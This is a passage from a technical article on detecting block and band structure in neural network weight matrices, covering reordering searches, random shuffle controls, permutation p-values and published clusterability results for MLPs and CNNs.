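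Simulated annealing can escape local minima by sometimes accepting a worse order. It accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/t), and gradually lowers the temperature t. For a Δ of 0.1, the probability is 37% at t = 0.1 and less than 1% at t = 0.02. Ermakov uses annealing to choose among masks. Each of 80 rounds can try a random mask, starting from the current order. This helps because a good order for six blocks is often a reasonable start for four. With twelve masks and 200 rows, annealing took 2.9 seconds and gave similar results to fitting every mask separately, which took 3.7 seconds. It would save more time with a larger set of masks.

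Alternating assignment makes larger moves. It uses the fact that the problem is easy when one axis is fixed, so it finds the best column order for the current rows, then the best row order for those columns, and so on. Ermakov illustrates it with a scrambled 6×6 matrix and a band of half-width 1:

```
5  1  0  3  0  0
1  5  1  3  3  0
0  1  5  0  3  3
3  3  0  5  1  0
0  3  3  1  5  1
0  0  3  0  1  5
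```

For each column c and each position p, the algorithm calculates a cost:

Q(p, c) = the squared weight of column c that would lie outside the mask at position p

The first column contains 5, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 0. At position 1 the band covers rows 1 and 2, so only the 3 lies outside and the penalty is 3² = 9. At position 3 the band covers rows 2 to 4, so the 5 lies outside and the penalty is 5² = 25. A column's penalty doesn't depend on where the other columns go, so the Hungarian algorithm can find the placement of all six columns with the lowest total penalty.

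In the example, the first column step exchanges columns 3 and 4, which reduces the squared weight outside the band from 90 to 74. A row step then reduces it to 40, and another column step reduces it to 8, the optimum. No step can raise this score, because a step can always leave the order unchanged. There are finitely many orders, so the score must eventually stop falling, but it can stop at a local minimum. For this reason, the search usually starts from the Fiedler order and is repeated from several random orders. For a recurrent layer, whose rows and columns must share an order, Ermakov's version keeps the best single order it has found and finishes with pairwise exchanges.

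### Recovering a planted band

To compare the methods, Ermakov built matrices with a known band, added noise and scrambled them, then measured how much of the squared weight outside the band each search removed. The rows and columns shared the same order. The table shows the results for bands of half-width 2 with Gaussian noise, averaged over 20 matrices per size.

| Neurons | Reverse Cuthill–McKee | Fiedler order and exchanges | FAQ | Alternating assignment |
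|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Reverse Cuthill–McKee numbers the nodes of a graph outwards from a starting node to reduce the bandwidth, so its low score mostly reflects a different goal. FAQ is a closer comparison because it minimises the same pattern distance, but it allows blends of several orders during the search and converts the blend to a single order at the end. On sparse matrices of zeros and ones with the same band, FAQ scored 0.20 at 500 neurons and alternating assignment scored 0.15. Many placements are equally good in such matrices, and the assignment steps stall on these ties. Ties are rare in trained weights, so the Gaussian results are probably a better guide to how the methods compare there.

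Much of the decline with size may come from the matrices rather than the search. The noise per entry stayed the same, while the number of cells outside the band grows roughly with n² and the number inside grows with n. In larger matrices, a larger share of the weight outside the band is therefore noise that no order can remove. Ermakov checked this for half-width 5 by measuring how much of that weight the true order removes.

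| Neurons | True order, fixed noise | Search, fixed noise | Search, noise reduced with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 4,000 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

With fixed noise, the search removed roughly two thirds to three quarters as much as the true order at every size. In the last column, the noise shrank as the matrix grew so that the true order always removed 0.80, and the search improved slightly with size. Ermakov did not repeat this check for half-width 2.

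A poor result on a real layer therefore has at least three possible explanations: the layer may have no band, the band may be too faint for any order to stand out, or the search may have stopped at a local minimum. At 8,000 neurons, a reduction of only 0.15 was compatible with a real band. To narrow down the explanations, one can plant a band in a random matrix of the layer's size, with realistic noise, and run the same search. If the search finds the planted band but nothing in the layer, the layer probably has no band of that width and strength. If it finds neither, the result doesn't show whether the layer has a band.

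Feedforward weight matrices have separate row and column orders. Ermakov's closest test to this case used 60×60 matrices of zeros and ones, in which each row had a run of 12 ones that started slightly later than the run in the row above. After 15% of the entries were flipped at random, alternating assignment from random starts put about 95% of column pairs in the right relative order, compared with 68% for spectral ordering. When alternating assignment started from the spectral order instead, it got only about 77% of pairs right, so a plausible start can lead to a worse local minimum than a random one.

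A low score outside the band also doesn't ensure an accurate order. Another test used 300 items with strong noise, where similarity faded with distance in the order. Alternating assignment put 99% of pairs in the right order when similarity extended over about 25 places, but only 63% when it extended over 6. No method did much better at the shorter range, where each item overlapped with only a few neighbours, which left little information about the overall order.

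Cheshire and Issartel (2026), in *Active Seriation*, prove that no algorithm can reliably recover every ordering when the signal is too weak. They measure the signal by squaring the smallest gap between neighbouring similarities, dividing by the variance of the noise, and multiplying by the number of measurements per item. If the result is below a constant times ln n, where n is the number of items, every algorithm fails at least half the time on some matrix. Their proof covers algorithms that choose which similarities to measure next, whereas a trained layer provides one fixed table. For fixed tables, they cite earlier studies suggesting that fast algorithms sometimes fall short of what is statistically possible. Newer algorithms have closed some of these gaps, but tend to be complicated.

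### Blocks near the limit of detection

Blocks have a similar limit. Ermakov tested random graphs of 500 nodes in four equal groups, with more edges inside groups than between them. A parameter λ measures the strength of the groups. Below the detectability threshold of λ = 1, no known fast method does better than chance at finding the groups in very large graphs.

At λ = 1.3 and an average of 16 edges per node, two nodes in the same group have about a 6.3% chance of being connected, and two in different groups about 2.2%. Alternating assignment with exchanges removed 33% of the weight outside the blocks, while the Bethe Hessian, a spectral method designed for sparse graphs, removed only 24%. But the Bethe Hessian's groups were closer to the true ones, with an agreement of 0.43 compared with 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance gives about 0. When the signal is this weak, some wrong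 divisions have few edges between groups by luck, and a search that optimizes the score can find them. Ermakov does not establish whether the best possible division would also be wrong or whether the search had stopped at a bad local minimum.

Starting alternating assignment from the Bethe Hessian's groups raised the agreement to 0.51, better than either method alone. At λ = 1.6, alternating assignment from random starts already beat the Bethe Hessian, 0.82 to 0.74, and by λ = 2.5 both were nearly perfect. A better score is therefore good evidence of better groups only when the groups are fairly strong. Since nobody knows λ for a trained layer, an analyst can compare the groups from several methods and starts, and has reason to doubt all of them if they differ widely.

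### The number and size of the blocks

Most of these methods need the number of blocks, k, as an input. The eigenvalues from spectral clustering can help estimate it, because k completely separate groups give exactly k eigenvalues of zero. When the groups are weakly connected to each other, the first k eigenvalues are small and the next is noticeably larger, though with noise there may be no clear jump.

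Another approach is to fit masks with different numbers of blocks and compare their density-normalised scores. This can fail badly when the matrix contains something besides blocks. In Ermakov's tests, the matrix contained two blocks, a rank-three component, and noise as strong as the signal, and the search selected six blocks or a band in all 20 runs.

The mask's block sizes also affect the result. Ermakov planted four groups with sizes in the ratio 1:1:2:2 at λ = 2. A mask with equal blocks reached an agreement of only 0.59 with the planted groups, while a mask with the true sizes reached 0.96. Taking the sizes from a spectral clustering, which requires no knowledge of the true groups, gave 0.89. On a network of political books with published groups of 49, 43 and 13, the equal-block mask improved the block score but brought the groups no closer to the published ones.

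## How can a random control show whether the structure is real?

A search through many orderings finds some structure in any matrix, even one filled with random numbers. To judge whether the blocks in a trained layer's heatmap are real, an analyst therefore needs to know how blocky a heatmap the same search produces from a random matrix.

### Blocks in the digits of π

The first sixteen digits of π make a convenient 4×4 matrix, since nobody arranged them in groups. Here they are in their usual order, and in the order that puts the most squared weight into two 2×2 blocks:

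```
usual order              best order
     c1 c2 c3 c4              c1 c3 c2 c4
r1    3  1  4  1         r1    3  4  1  1
r2    5  9  2  6         r4    9  9  7  3
r3    5  3  5  8         r2    5  2  9  6
r4    9  7  9  3         r3    5  5  3  8
```

The blocks hold 57% of the squared weight on the left and 73% on the right. The search had only 18 distinct arrangements to choose from. Four rows split into two pairs in three ways, as do four columns, and each row split can be matched with each column split in two ways, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Every entry inside the blocks in one of these two matchings is outside them in the other, so the two shares of squared weight add up to one. The best arrangement of any 4×4 matrix therefore has at least half the squared weight in its blocks.

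In larger matrices, searching for two blocks gains less. For a large n×n matrix of independent random entries, the best share in two equal blocks is at most about

1/2 + σ/(μ√n)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared entries. The estimate follows from the size of a random matrix's largest singular value. With Gaussian entries and n = 512 it comes to 56%. Sparse masks gain more in proportion. A diagonal in the same matrix has a chance share of 1/512, or 0.2%, and matching each row to one of its largest entries raises that several times over.

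The n-cut behaves the same way. Dividing a network at random into 12 equal groups gives an n-cut of about 11, because about eleven twelfths of each group's connection strength leads out of it. Filan and colleagues ran their spectral clustering on 100 untrained networks and got values between 10.2 and 10.4. With four groups, a random division gives about 3, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of their study, reports values between 2.3 and 2.45 for 200 untrained networks. Since none of these networks had been trained, the clustering presumably achieved the lower values by exploiting chance variation and the division into layers.

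A control has to go through the same search as the trained matrix, with the same starting orders, number of restarts and choice of masks, because almost any layer would look structured after reordering if it were compared with a random matrix left in its original order.

### Sorted weights in VGG16

A plot in Qiu and Suda's *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020) needed such a control. They plotted the incoming weights of each neuron in one layer of VGG16, an image classifier, as a row of points. The layer has 4,096 neurons, which receive the output of the last convolutional layer. The plot looked jumbled, but when they sorted each neuron's weights by value, the 4,096 curves lay almost on top of one another. They saw similar patterns in most other layers and in every other pre-trained image network they tested, and concluded that training stores features mostly in the order of the weights.

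This kind of sorting orders each neuron's weights separately, so it is not a permutation of neurons or inputs, and a column of the sorted picture no longer corresponds to one input.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020), one reviewer noted that sorting random Gaussian samples gives similar plots. The network had probably started from Gaussian weights, and a penalty on large weights could have kept them roughly Gaussian. Qiu and Suda replied that their point was the similarity between the neurons of one matrix, and that networks started from uniform weights had also ended up with roughly Gaussian weights and matching profiles. The reviewer was still not fully convinced, because all the profiles shown came from networks pre-trained on the same collection of photographs.

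A control that shuffles all the entries of the layer turns each neuron's weights into a random sample from one pool, and the sorted curves of large samples from one pool nearly coincide. The overlap in VGG16 shows that the neurons have similar distributions of weights, but not where the network stores information. Qiu and Suda had better evidence for their conclusion from a separate experiment, in which they trained a network on handwritten digits only by rearranging each neuron's initial random weights. The network reached a test error of about 0.24%.

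### What each control keeps

Different random controls preserve different properties of the trained network. Comparing the network with a control can only reveal differences in the properties that the control destroys.

| Control | What stays the same | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Layer sizes | Training changed the score |
| Shuffle of all entries | Each matrix's set of values | The positions of the weights matter |
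| Shuffle of non-zero entries | The values and which connections exist | The sizes of the remaining weights matter |
| Random matrix with the same row and column strengths | Total strength of each neuron and input | Strengths alone do not explain the score |
| Random mask | The whole matrix | The shape of the mask matters |
| Permuted outgoing weights | Each matrix taken by itself | Incoming and outgoing weights share groups |

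Fresh initialisation is the weakest of these controls, because training changes the distribution of the weights as well as their positions. Filan and colleagues trained 20 networks on images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn, and then pruned them by setting 90% of the weights to zero. Pruning lowered the n-cut from about 10.3 to about 9.3, because a sparse random network is easier to divide than a dense one. If the pruned networks were compared only with fresh ones, this drop would look like newly acquired structure. When they shuffled the entries of each pruned matrix and clustered the results, the shuffles also averaged about 9.3, and none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles.

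Shuffling all the entries corrects for this because it preserves the distribution of values, including the number of zeros. Relative clusterability compares a trained network's n-cut with the n-cuts of such shuffles. In convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues shuffle the connections between channels, moving the small filter that links two channels as a unit.

Shuffling only the non-zero entries leaves every zero in place. In Filan and colleagues' pruned networks, these shuffles were easier to divide into groups than full shuffles, so pruning had removed weights in places that favour groups. The trained networks were easier still to divide, so the sizes of the remaining weights also contributed. However, this control can miss block structure that comes from the positions of the zeros. In the four-neuron network from the first section, all the zeros lie outside the blocks, so shuffling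 the non-zero weights leaves the blocks perfect and the trained network scores no better than the control. Equal scores show only that the sizes of the remaining weights add nothing to the pattern of connections.

Recurrent layers need a further adjustment because their rows and columns share one order, so reordering never moves a neuron's connection to itself off the diagonal. Ermakov shows that the average share of weight inside a mask then depends on how much weight was on the diagonal to begin with. If neurons have strong connections to themselves, a plain shuffle scatters those weights over the whole matrix, and the trained layer can have more of its weight inside a band mask than the shuffled one for that reason alone. Shuffling the diagonal and off-diagonal entries separately avoids the problem.

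### Strong neurons and blank pixels

A plain shuffle also evens out the strengths of the rows and columns, so a matrix can look more structured than its shuffled copies without having any grouping. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and 512 inputs. Half the neurons are strong, with squared weights nine times those of the other half, and half the inputs are strong by the same factor. The squared weights are then in the ratio 81 to 9 to 1, depending on whether both the neuron and the input are strong, only one is, or neither is. Every neuron divides its weight among the inputs in the same proportions, so the neurons can't be grouped by which inputs they weight most heavily.

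A two-block mask still fits well. Listing the strong neurons and strong inputs first puts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the squared weight in one block and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% in the other, for a total of 82%. By the estimate above, a shuffle of the same entries reaches at most about 56%. The layer would score higher than every shuffle, and its heatmap would have a bright corner that an analyst might mistake for a module.

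The n-cut is less vulnerable, because it divides by the volume of each group. Suppose the absolute weights of a single matrix have this proportional form, and a group contains a share p of the neurons' total strength and a share q of the inputs'. Its term in the n-cut is

1 − 2pq/(p + q)

The fraction is at most (p + q)/2, and these bounds add up to one over all groups. The n-cut of k groups is therefore at least k − 1, the chance value, however the analyst chooses the groups.

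Blank pixels can mislead in a similar way. The border of a handwritten digit image is nearly always blank, so its inputs are zero. Training examples therefore barely change the weights attached to those inputs, and a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero. Suppose half the columns are zero, the rest contain independent Gaussian weights, and the analyst compares neurons by their absolute weights. The distance between two typical rows is then about 27% shorter than in a shuffle of the same matrix, because all the rows have zeros in the same columns. A path through the neurons would be much shorter than in the controls, although the neurons have nothing in common except that their nonzero weights are all on the middle of the image.

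Removing constant inputs and rescaling the neurons before the search deals with the simplest cases. A more general remedy is a control that keeps the strength of every row and column. For a pruned matrix, where the question is which connections exist, one can repeatedly pick two rows and two columns with connections in opposite corners and switch the corners:

```
1 0         0 1
0 1    →    1 0
```

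Each switch leaves the number of connections in every row and column unchanged. For a matrix without zeros, one can shuffle the entries and then rescale the rows and columns in turn until their sums of squares match those of the trained matrix. The rescaling changes the individual values, so unlike a plain shuffle, this control does not preserve their exact distribution. In the example with strong neurons and inputs, this control would also score about 82%, so the apparent blocks would no longer stand out.

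### Random masks

A control can randomise the pattern instead of the matrix. It uses a mask that allows the same number of positions as the block or band mask but scatters them at random, and the search fits the trained matrix to this mask as well as it can. If the random mask fits nearly as well as the block or band mask, most of the good fit came from the freedom to move large entries into any set of positions of that size.

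Ermakov used this control on 200×200 matrices that contained a known pattern and noise of equal strength. The task was to reconstruct the original matrix by keeping the entries inside the mask and fitting a rank-three matrix to the rest. In the results below, a score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means one no better than the noisy matrix.

| Pattern | Share of positions allowed | Best low-rank fit without a mask | Random mask | True mask |
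|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Four blocks | 0.250 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Arrowhead | 0.015 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

A random mask achieved about two thirds of the true mask's quality for the band, but less than a third for blocks. An analyst who compared the band only with a low-rank fit would therefore have greatly overestimated how much its shape contributed. When Ermakov added a rank-three component as strong as the pattern, the gap for the band narrowed to 0.66 for the random mask against 0.77 for the true one.

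On Ermakov's 60×60 matrices with staggered runs of ones, a random mask and a block mask of the same density both recovered almost none of the column order. Recovery in this case depended almost entirely on the mask's shape.

Random masks do not solve the problem of unequal strengths. A random mask allows about half the positions in every part of the matrix, so its allowed positions are not concentrated in the bright corner from the previous example, and the block mask would easily outperform it.

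Each mask also needs its own random controls, because searching lowers the density-normalised score by a different amount for each mask. Ermakov therefore gives no universal cut-off for rejecting a pattern and leaves calibrating each mask to future work.

### From controls to p-values

Once the trained matrix and N controls have been through the same search, the usual p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(N + 1)

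where r is the number of controls that score at least as well as the trained matrix. The added ones count the trained matrix as a member of the set. If it were just another shuffle, every place in the ranking of N + 1 matrices would be equally likely.

With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or 0.0196, no matter how much better the trained matrix scores than the shuffled ones. Filan and colleagues used 50 shuffles for most of their networks, which is why they report how many networks had p < 0.02. They used 100 for large image classifiers and 320 when they varied the number of groups.

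The z-score measures how many standard deviations of the controls separate the trained matrix's score from the average control. It can show whether the trained matrix beat the controls narrowly or widely, but it depends heavily on how much the controls vary. Among Filan and colleagues' image classifiers, ResNet-18 had an n-cut 7% below its shuffles and a z-score of about 2, while ResNet-34 was only 0.9% below its shuffles but dozens of standard deviations away. Both had the smallest p-value that 100 shuffles allow. Converting a z-score into a probability also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* warns that they may not. Reports should also give the size of the difference alongside both statistics. That earlier study describes its trained networks as still rather monolithic in absolute terms, even though most of them beat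 all of their shuffles.

Trying several masks or numbers of blocks makes it more likely that one will pass the test by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of attempts, so an analyst who tries 12 masks at the 5% level needs a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. That takes at least 240 shuffles per mask. With 50 shuffles, even three masks are too many, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/51, is above 0.05/3.

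Alternatively, the analyst can repeat the whole selection on every control. The search chooses the best mask for each shuffled matrix, as it did for the trained one, and the analyst compares the winning scores. This requires only one p-value and accounts for overlap between the masks. It works best if the scores are first put on a common scale, for example by ranking each one against the scores of shuffles fitted to the same mask.

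The result can depend heavily on the number of groups. Filan and colleagues tested 40 pruned networks with different numbers of groups. With four, seven or ten groups, the trained network came out ahead of all 320 shuffles in 116 of the 120 comparisons. With two groups, it did so in none of the 40. Reporting only the most favourable number of groups, or testing only two groups, would have been misleading.

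Repeating the training is often more informative than adding shuffles. If five independently trained networks each beat all 50 of their shuffles, the probability of this by chance is (1/51)⁵, or about 1 in 345 million. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* found that 47 of 60 networks beat all 320 shuffles, while chance alone would have produced about 0.2 such networks on average. The study made no Bonferroni correction. No single network could have passed the corrected threshold of 0.0008 for 60 tests, since the smallest possible p-value was 1/321, or about 0.003. Repeating the training doesn't help if the control is the wrong one. For example, five networks trained on images with the same blank border would all benefit from that border when compared with their shuffles.

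Some formal tests of block models use random-matrix theory instead of shuffling. They assume that all entries in a block have the same mean and spread, subtract the estimated means, divide by the estimated spreads, and calculate the largest singular value of what remains. The theory predicts how large that value should be for pure noise, and a larger value indicates that the model has too few groups. Watanabe and Suzuki developed a test of this kind for rectangular matrices. Trained weights fit the assumptions poorly. Positive and negative weights can average to zero in every block, so the analyst may have to test absolute or squared weights. Differences in overall strength between neurons in the same group then leave a pattern in the remainder, which the test counts as evidence for more groups.

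### Testing the groups on outgoing weights

All the controls so far judge an ordering by the same weights that the search used to choose it. A held-out test judges it by different ones. In a network with one hidden layer, it could work like this:

1. Divide the hidden neurons into groups using only their incoming weights, W₁.
2. Measure how much more similar the outgoing weights in W₂ are within groups than between groups.
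3. Permute the columns of W₂ at random, so that each neuron receives another neuron's outgoing weights, and measure again with the same groups.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and calculate the p-value as before.

The search doesn't use W₂, so it cannot create agreement between the two matrices. Step 3 doesn't require a new search, because W₁ and the groups stay the same.

The test needs enough neurons to produce a small p-value. In the four-neuron network, 8 of the 24 permutations keep both pairs together, so even perfect agreement gives p = 1/3. With twelve neurons in three groups of four, only one permutation in 5,775 keeps all the groups together.

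A negative result does not rule out groups in W₁, since neurons that share inputs may send their results to different outputs. A positive result is stronger evidence, but strength may again be a confounder. If neurons with large incoming weights also tend to have large outgoing weights, groups based on strength will agree across the two matrices. Kumar and Najan found signs of such a link in a test of 24 tiny networks. In 19 of them, the sizes of incoming and outgoing weights agreed better in the original network than after the outgoing weights were permuted. Scaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to length one before comparing them removes this effect.

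Kumar and Najan developed the permutation in step 3 for a different purpose. Language models can sometimes predict what a small network will output from its weights alone. They might do this by carrying out the network's calculation, or by recognising telltale statistics, which Kumar and Najan call fingerprints. A compensated permutation cannot separate the two explanations, because the right answer stays the same. So they permute only the columns of the final matrix, replacing W₂ by W₂P, which changes the function but not the statistics of either matrix. A model that relies on those statistics should repeat its old answer, and one that does the calculation should give the new one. (Studies of diagonal structure use a related control, which pairs matrices from different layers.)

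The permutation does not always change the function. Outputs stay the same for every input x that satisfies

W₂(P − I)φ(W₁x + b₁) = 0

for instance when P only swaps neurons that are inactive or have identical outgoing weights. Kumar and Najan therefore set conditions that an experiment must meet:

- A method that uses only the preserved statistics must already predict the original networks' behaviour. Otherwise there is no fingerprint for a model to rely on.
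- The permutation must preserve what it should preserve, and must change the predicted property in most networks.
- The change must be specific to the chosen permutation. If any random swap has the same effect, a model can give the right answer without following the actual connections.
- The experimenters must be able to verify which model gave the answers.

None of the naturally trained networks they examined met all of these conditions. On 60 small image classifiers, weight statistics predicted accuracy, at least for types of network already in the training data. But the accuracy after one random swap of two columns also predicted the accuracy after the chosen permutation, with a correlation of 0.975. When they predicted the class of each image, a random swap typically reproduced only 13.8% of the changed predictions, so the effect was specific to the chosen permutation. On this task, however,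 the two methods based on preserved information did worse than always naming the network's most common class.

The conditions held only in networks built for the purpose, with a planted rule linking each neuron's incoming weights to its outgoing ones. A program that followed this rule without using the new pairing got 94.8% of the original predictions right, but gave the new answer for only 5.7% of the predictions that the permutation had changed. A program that did the full calculation got all of them right. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, gave the new answer for 90.6% of them and the old answer for 1.0%.

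These experiments did not test for blocks, and Kumar and Najan deliberately chose permutations that change the function. An analyst calculating a p-value for the held-out test instead has to sample from all permutations, including those that only swap neurons within a group and leave the score unchanged. Excluding those permutations would make the controls look worse than chance and the p-value too small.

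## Do trained networks have block structure?

Many trained networks divide into groups of neurons slightly more cleanly than their shuffled copies do, but the groups are far from separate. In small fully connected networks, more than half of a group's connection strength typically leads out of the group. Some kinds of network divide no better than their shuffled copies, and a few divide much worse.

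### Fully connected networks

The most extensive measurements date from 2021, when Filan and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) to classify small images. In an MLP, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They trained each network for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, then for 20 more while gradually pruning it until 90% of its weights were zero. Before and after pruning, they divided each network's neurons into 12 groups and compared the network's n-cut with those of 50 shuffled copies.

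They also varied the training method. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise the absolute and squared values of the weights, respectively. The table shows averages over five networks per method, all trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

| Training method | Pruned | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
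|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the pattern was almost the same. All 20 networks trained without a penalty had more block structure than their shuffled versions, but only 3 of the 20 trained with a penalty did.

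Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it. This share is 74% for the pruned plain networks and 70% for those with dropout, compared with 77% for the shuffles of both. A heatmap sorted by these groups would therefore have blocks only somewhat brighter than their surroundings. Pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14 for the plain networks and by 0.98 for their shuffles, so most of the drop came from having fewer connections.

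In the earlier experiments of *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four groups, networks trained with dropout were easier to divide, and their n-cuts barely overlapped with those of networks trained without it. This was unexpected, because a neuron that cannot rely on any single input has a reason to spread its weights over many, which should blur the groups. Dropout made the most difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Without dropout, only one of ten pruned MLPs was easier to divide than all 320 of its shuffles, and five were harder to divide than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were easier to divide than all of their shuffles.

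Shuffling only the non-zero weights gave lower n-cuts than shuffling all the weights, and Filan and colleagues found that this gap was much wider after training with dropout. Dropout therefore seems to influence which connections survive pruning, as well as how strong they are.

### Why a low n-cut can still lose to the shuffles

A network can have a low n-cut, which Filan and colleagues call absolute clusterability, without having relative clusterability. For example, before pruning, the L1 networks had the lowest n-cut of any digit network, but their shuffles had much lower n-cuts.

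A likely reason is that the L1 penalty pushes most weights towards zero, so a few large weights make up most of the total strength. How easily such a network divides depends on whether those weights belong to the same neurons. These two matrices each contain four ones:

```
one neuron       scattered
1 1 1 1          1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 1
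```

On the left, a single neuron has all the connections, so any division into two groups has to cut at least one of them. The lowest possible n-cut is 1 + 1/7, or about 1.14. On the right, the connections form four separate pairs, and the n-cut is zero. There are 1,820 ways to place four ones in the grid, and 1,200 of them leave at least two unconnected parts, so about two thirds of all shuffles have an n-cut of zero. (As in the experiments, neurons without connections don't count.)

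L1 training may concentrate the few strong weights on the same neurons. Shuffling would then break up that concentration and make the network much easier to divide, which would explain the results in the table. This is a conjecture, and L1 doesn't have this effect on one of the tasks below.

### Convolutional networks

For convolutional networks (CNNs), the nodes of the graph are channels. Filan and colleagues left out the input layer and the final fully connected layers. Their small CNNs had three convolutional layers of 64 channels. After pruning, none of the 40 networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Before pruning, 13 of the 40 were, including all ten trained with an L2 penalty. The L2 result is hard to interpret because the penalties had irregular effects and sometimes produced spuriously clusterable networks.

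Results were mixed for a larger CNN, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Only one of 25 unpruned networks had stronger block structure than its shuffles. After pruning, nine of the ten networks trained with dropout did, but none of the other 15 did. When dropout was the only regularisation, the pruned networks had an average n-cut of 6.34, about 20% lower than the 7.98 for their shuffles. With no regularisation, the pruned networks had a higher average n-cut than their shuffles, 8.13 against 3.60.

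Other researchers had trained the six large image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99 of its shuffles. The differences were small, for example 7.80 against 8.21 for VGG-16 and 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, at 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so almost all of its absolute clusterability comes from its architecture. That architecture splits the computation into parallel branches, which stay in place when the weights are shuffled within each layer. There was only one copy of each classifier, so these results don't show how much the n-cut would vary between training runs.

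### Tasks that favour separate processing

Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained MLPs on pairs of images, each squeezed to half its width and placed side by side. In the "same" task, both images belong to one class, which the network has to predict. In the "different" task, the two classes are random, and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and a 5 give 2. A network can solve the "same" task from one half, but for the "different" task it has to recognise both images and then combine the results. Separate groups for the two halves should therefore be more useful in the "different" task.

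The table gives the average n-cut of five networks, with the average of their shuffles in brackets.

| Images | Pruned | "Same" task | "Different" task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 10.04 (10.10) | 9.87 (10.31) |
| Digits | yes | 8.92 (9.04) | 8.46 (9.18) |
| Clothing | no | 9.78 (9.92) | 9.88 (10.25) |
| Clothing | yes | 8.45 (8.80) | 8.64 (9.05) |

All 20 networks trained on the "different" task had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 trained on the "same" task. The gap between the networks and their shuffles was wider for the "different" task in every row, although only slightly for pruned clothing networks. For clothing, however, the n-cut itself was higher in the "different" task, so the hypothesis holds only for relative clusterability.

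Task difficulty is another possible explanation. The "different" task is harder, with a test accuracy of about 92% on digits compared with 99%, and about 71% on clothing compared with 94%. This difficulty may have affected the weights independently of any benefit from separate processing. The n-cut also does not measure whether the groups correspond to the left and right images, which would require checking which pixels each group receives.

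A CNN applies the same filters at every position, so position is a poor way to separate two images. The small CNNs therefore received the two images in separate input channels, like the colours of a photograph. In the "different" version, four of 20 networks, all unpruned, had stronger block structure than their shuffled versions. In the "same" version, none of 20 did.

The clearest result came from a task with shared intermediate steps. An MLP received two numbers, x and y, and had to calculate 512 polynomials, each a sum of terms such as x² or xy². Each term appears in half of the polynomials, so a network could calculate the terms separately and then combine them. All ten networks trained without a penalty had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, and after pruning their average n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffles. All five pruned L1 networks also had lower n-cuts than their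 shuffles, unlike those trained on images.

Filan and colleagues tested a related idea, that different groups of neurons handle different kinds of input, and found no support for it. They mixed the digits with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If each kind of image had its own part of the network, the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone. Without dropout it was 7.96 or 8.26, depending on how they assigned the classes, both between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits.

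Groups can form even when the data contain nothing meaningful. Ten MLPs trained without dropout memorised random labels for 3,000 images made of random pixels. All ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, averaging 8.75 against 9.15, a wider gap than for the plain digit networks. Blank image borders cannot explain this, because the random images have none. The networks in the previous section that failed to learn their random labels showed no such advantage, nor did others trained for 1,000 epochs. The groups therefore seem to develop as a network fits its training data, and their presence is not evidence that the network has divided a task into meaningful parts.

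### Neural persistence and the later layers

*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these findings. It used neural persistence, a measure of the complexity of a weight matrix, and reported that the later layers of deep networks have no relevant spatial structure.

To calculate it, one divides the absolute weights by the largest weight in the network and treats the rows and columns of one matrix as the nodes of a graph. The maximum spanning tree is the set of connections with the greatest total weight that links all the nodes without forming a loop. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, it has n + m − 1 connections. If their weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the normalised neural persistence is

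√(1 + (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + …) / √(n + m − 1)

Reordering the rows or columns does not change it.

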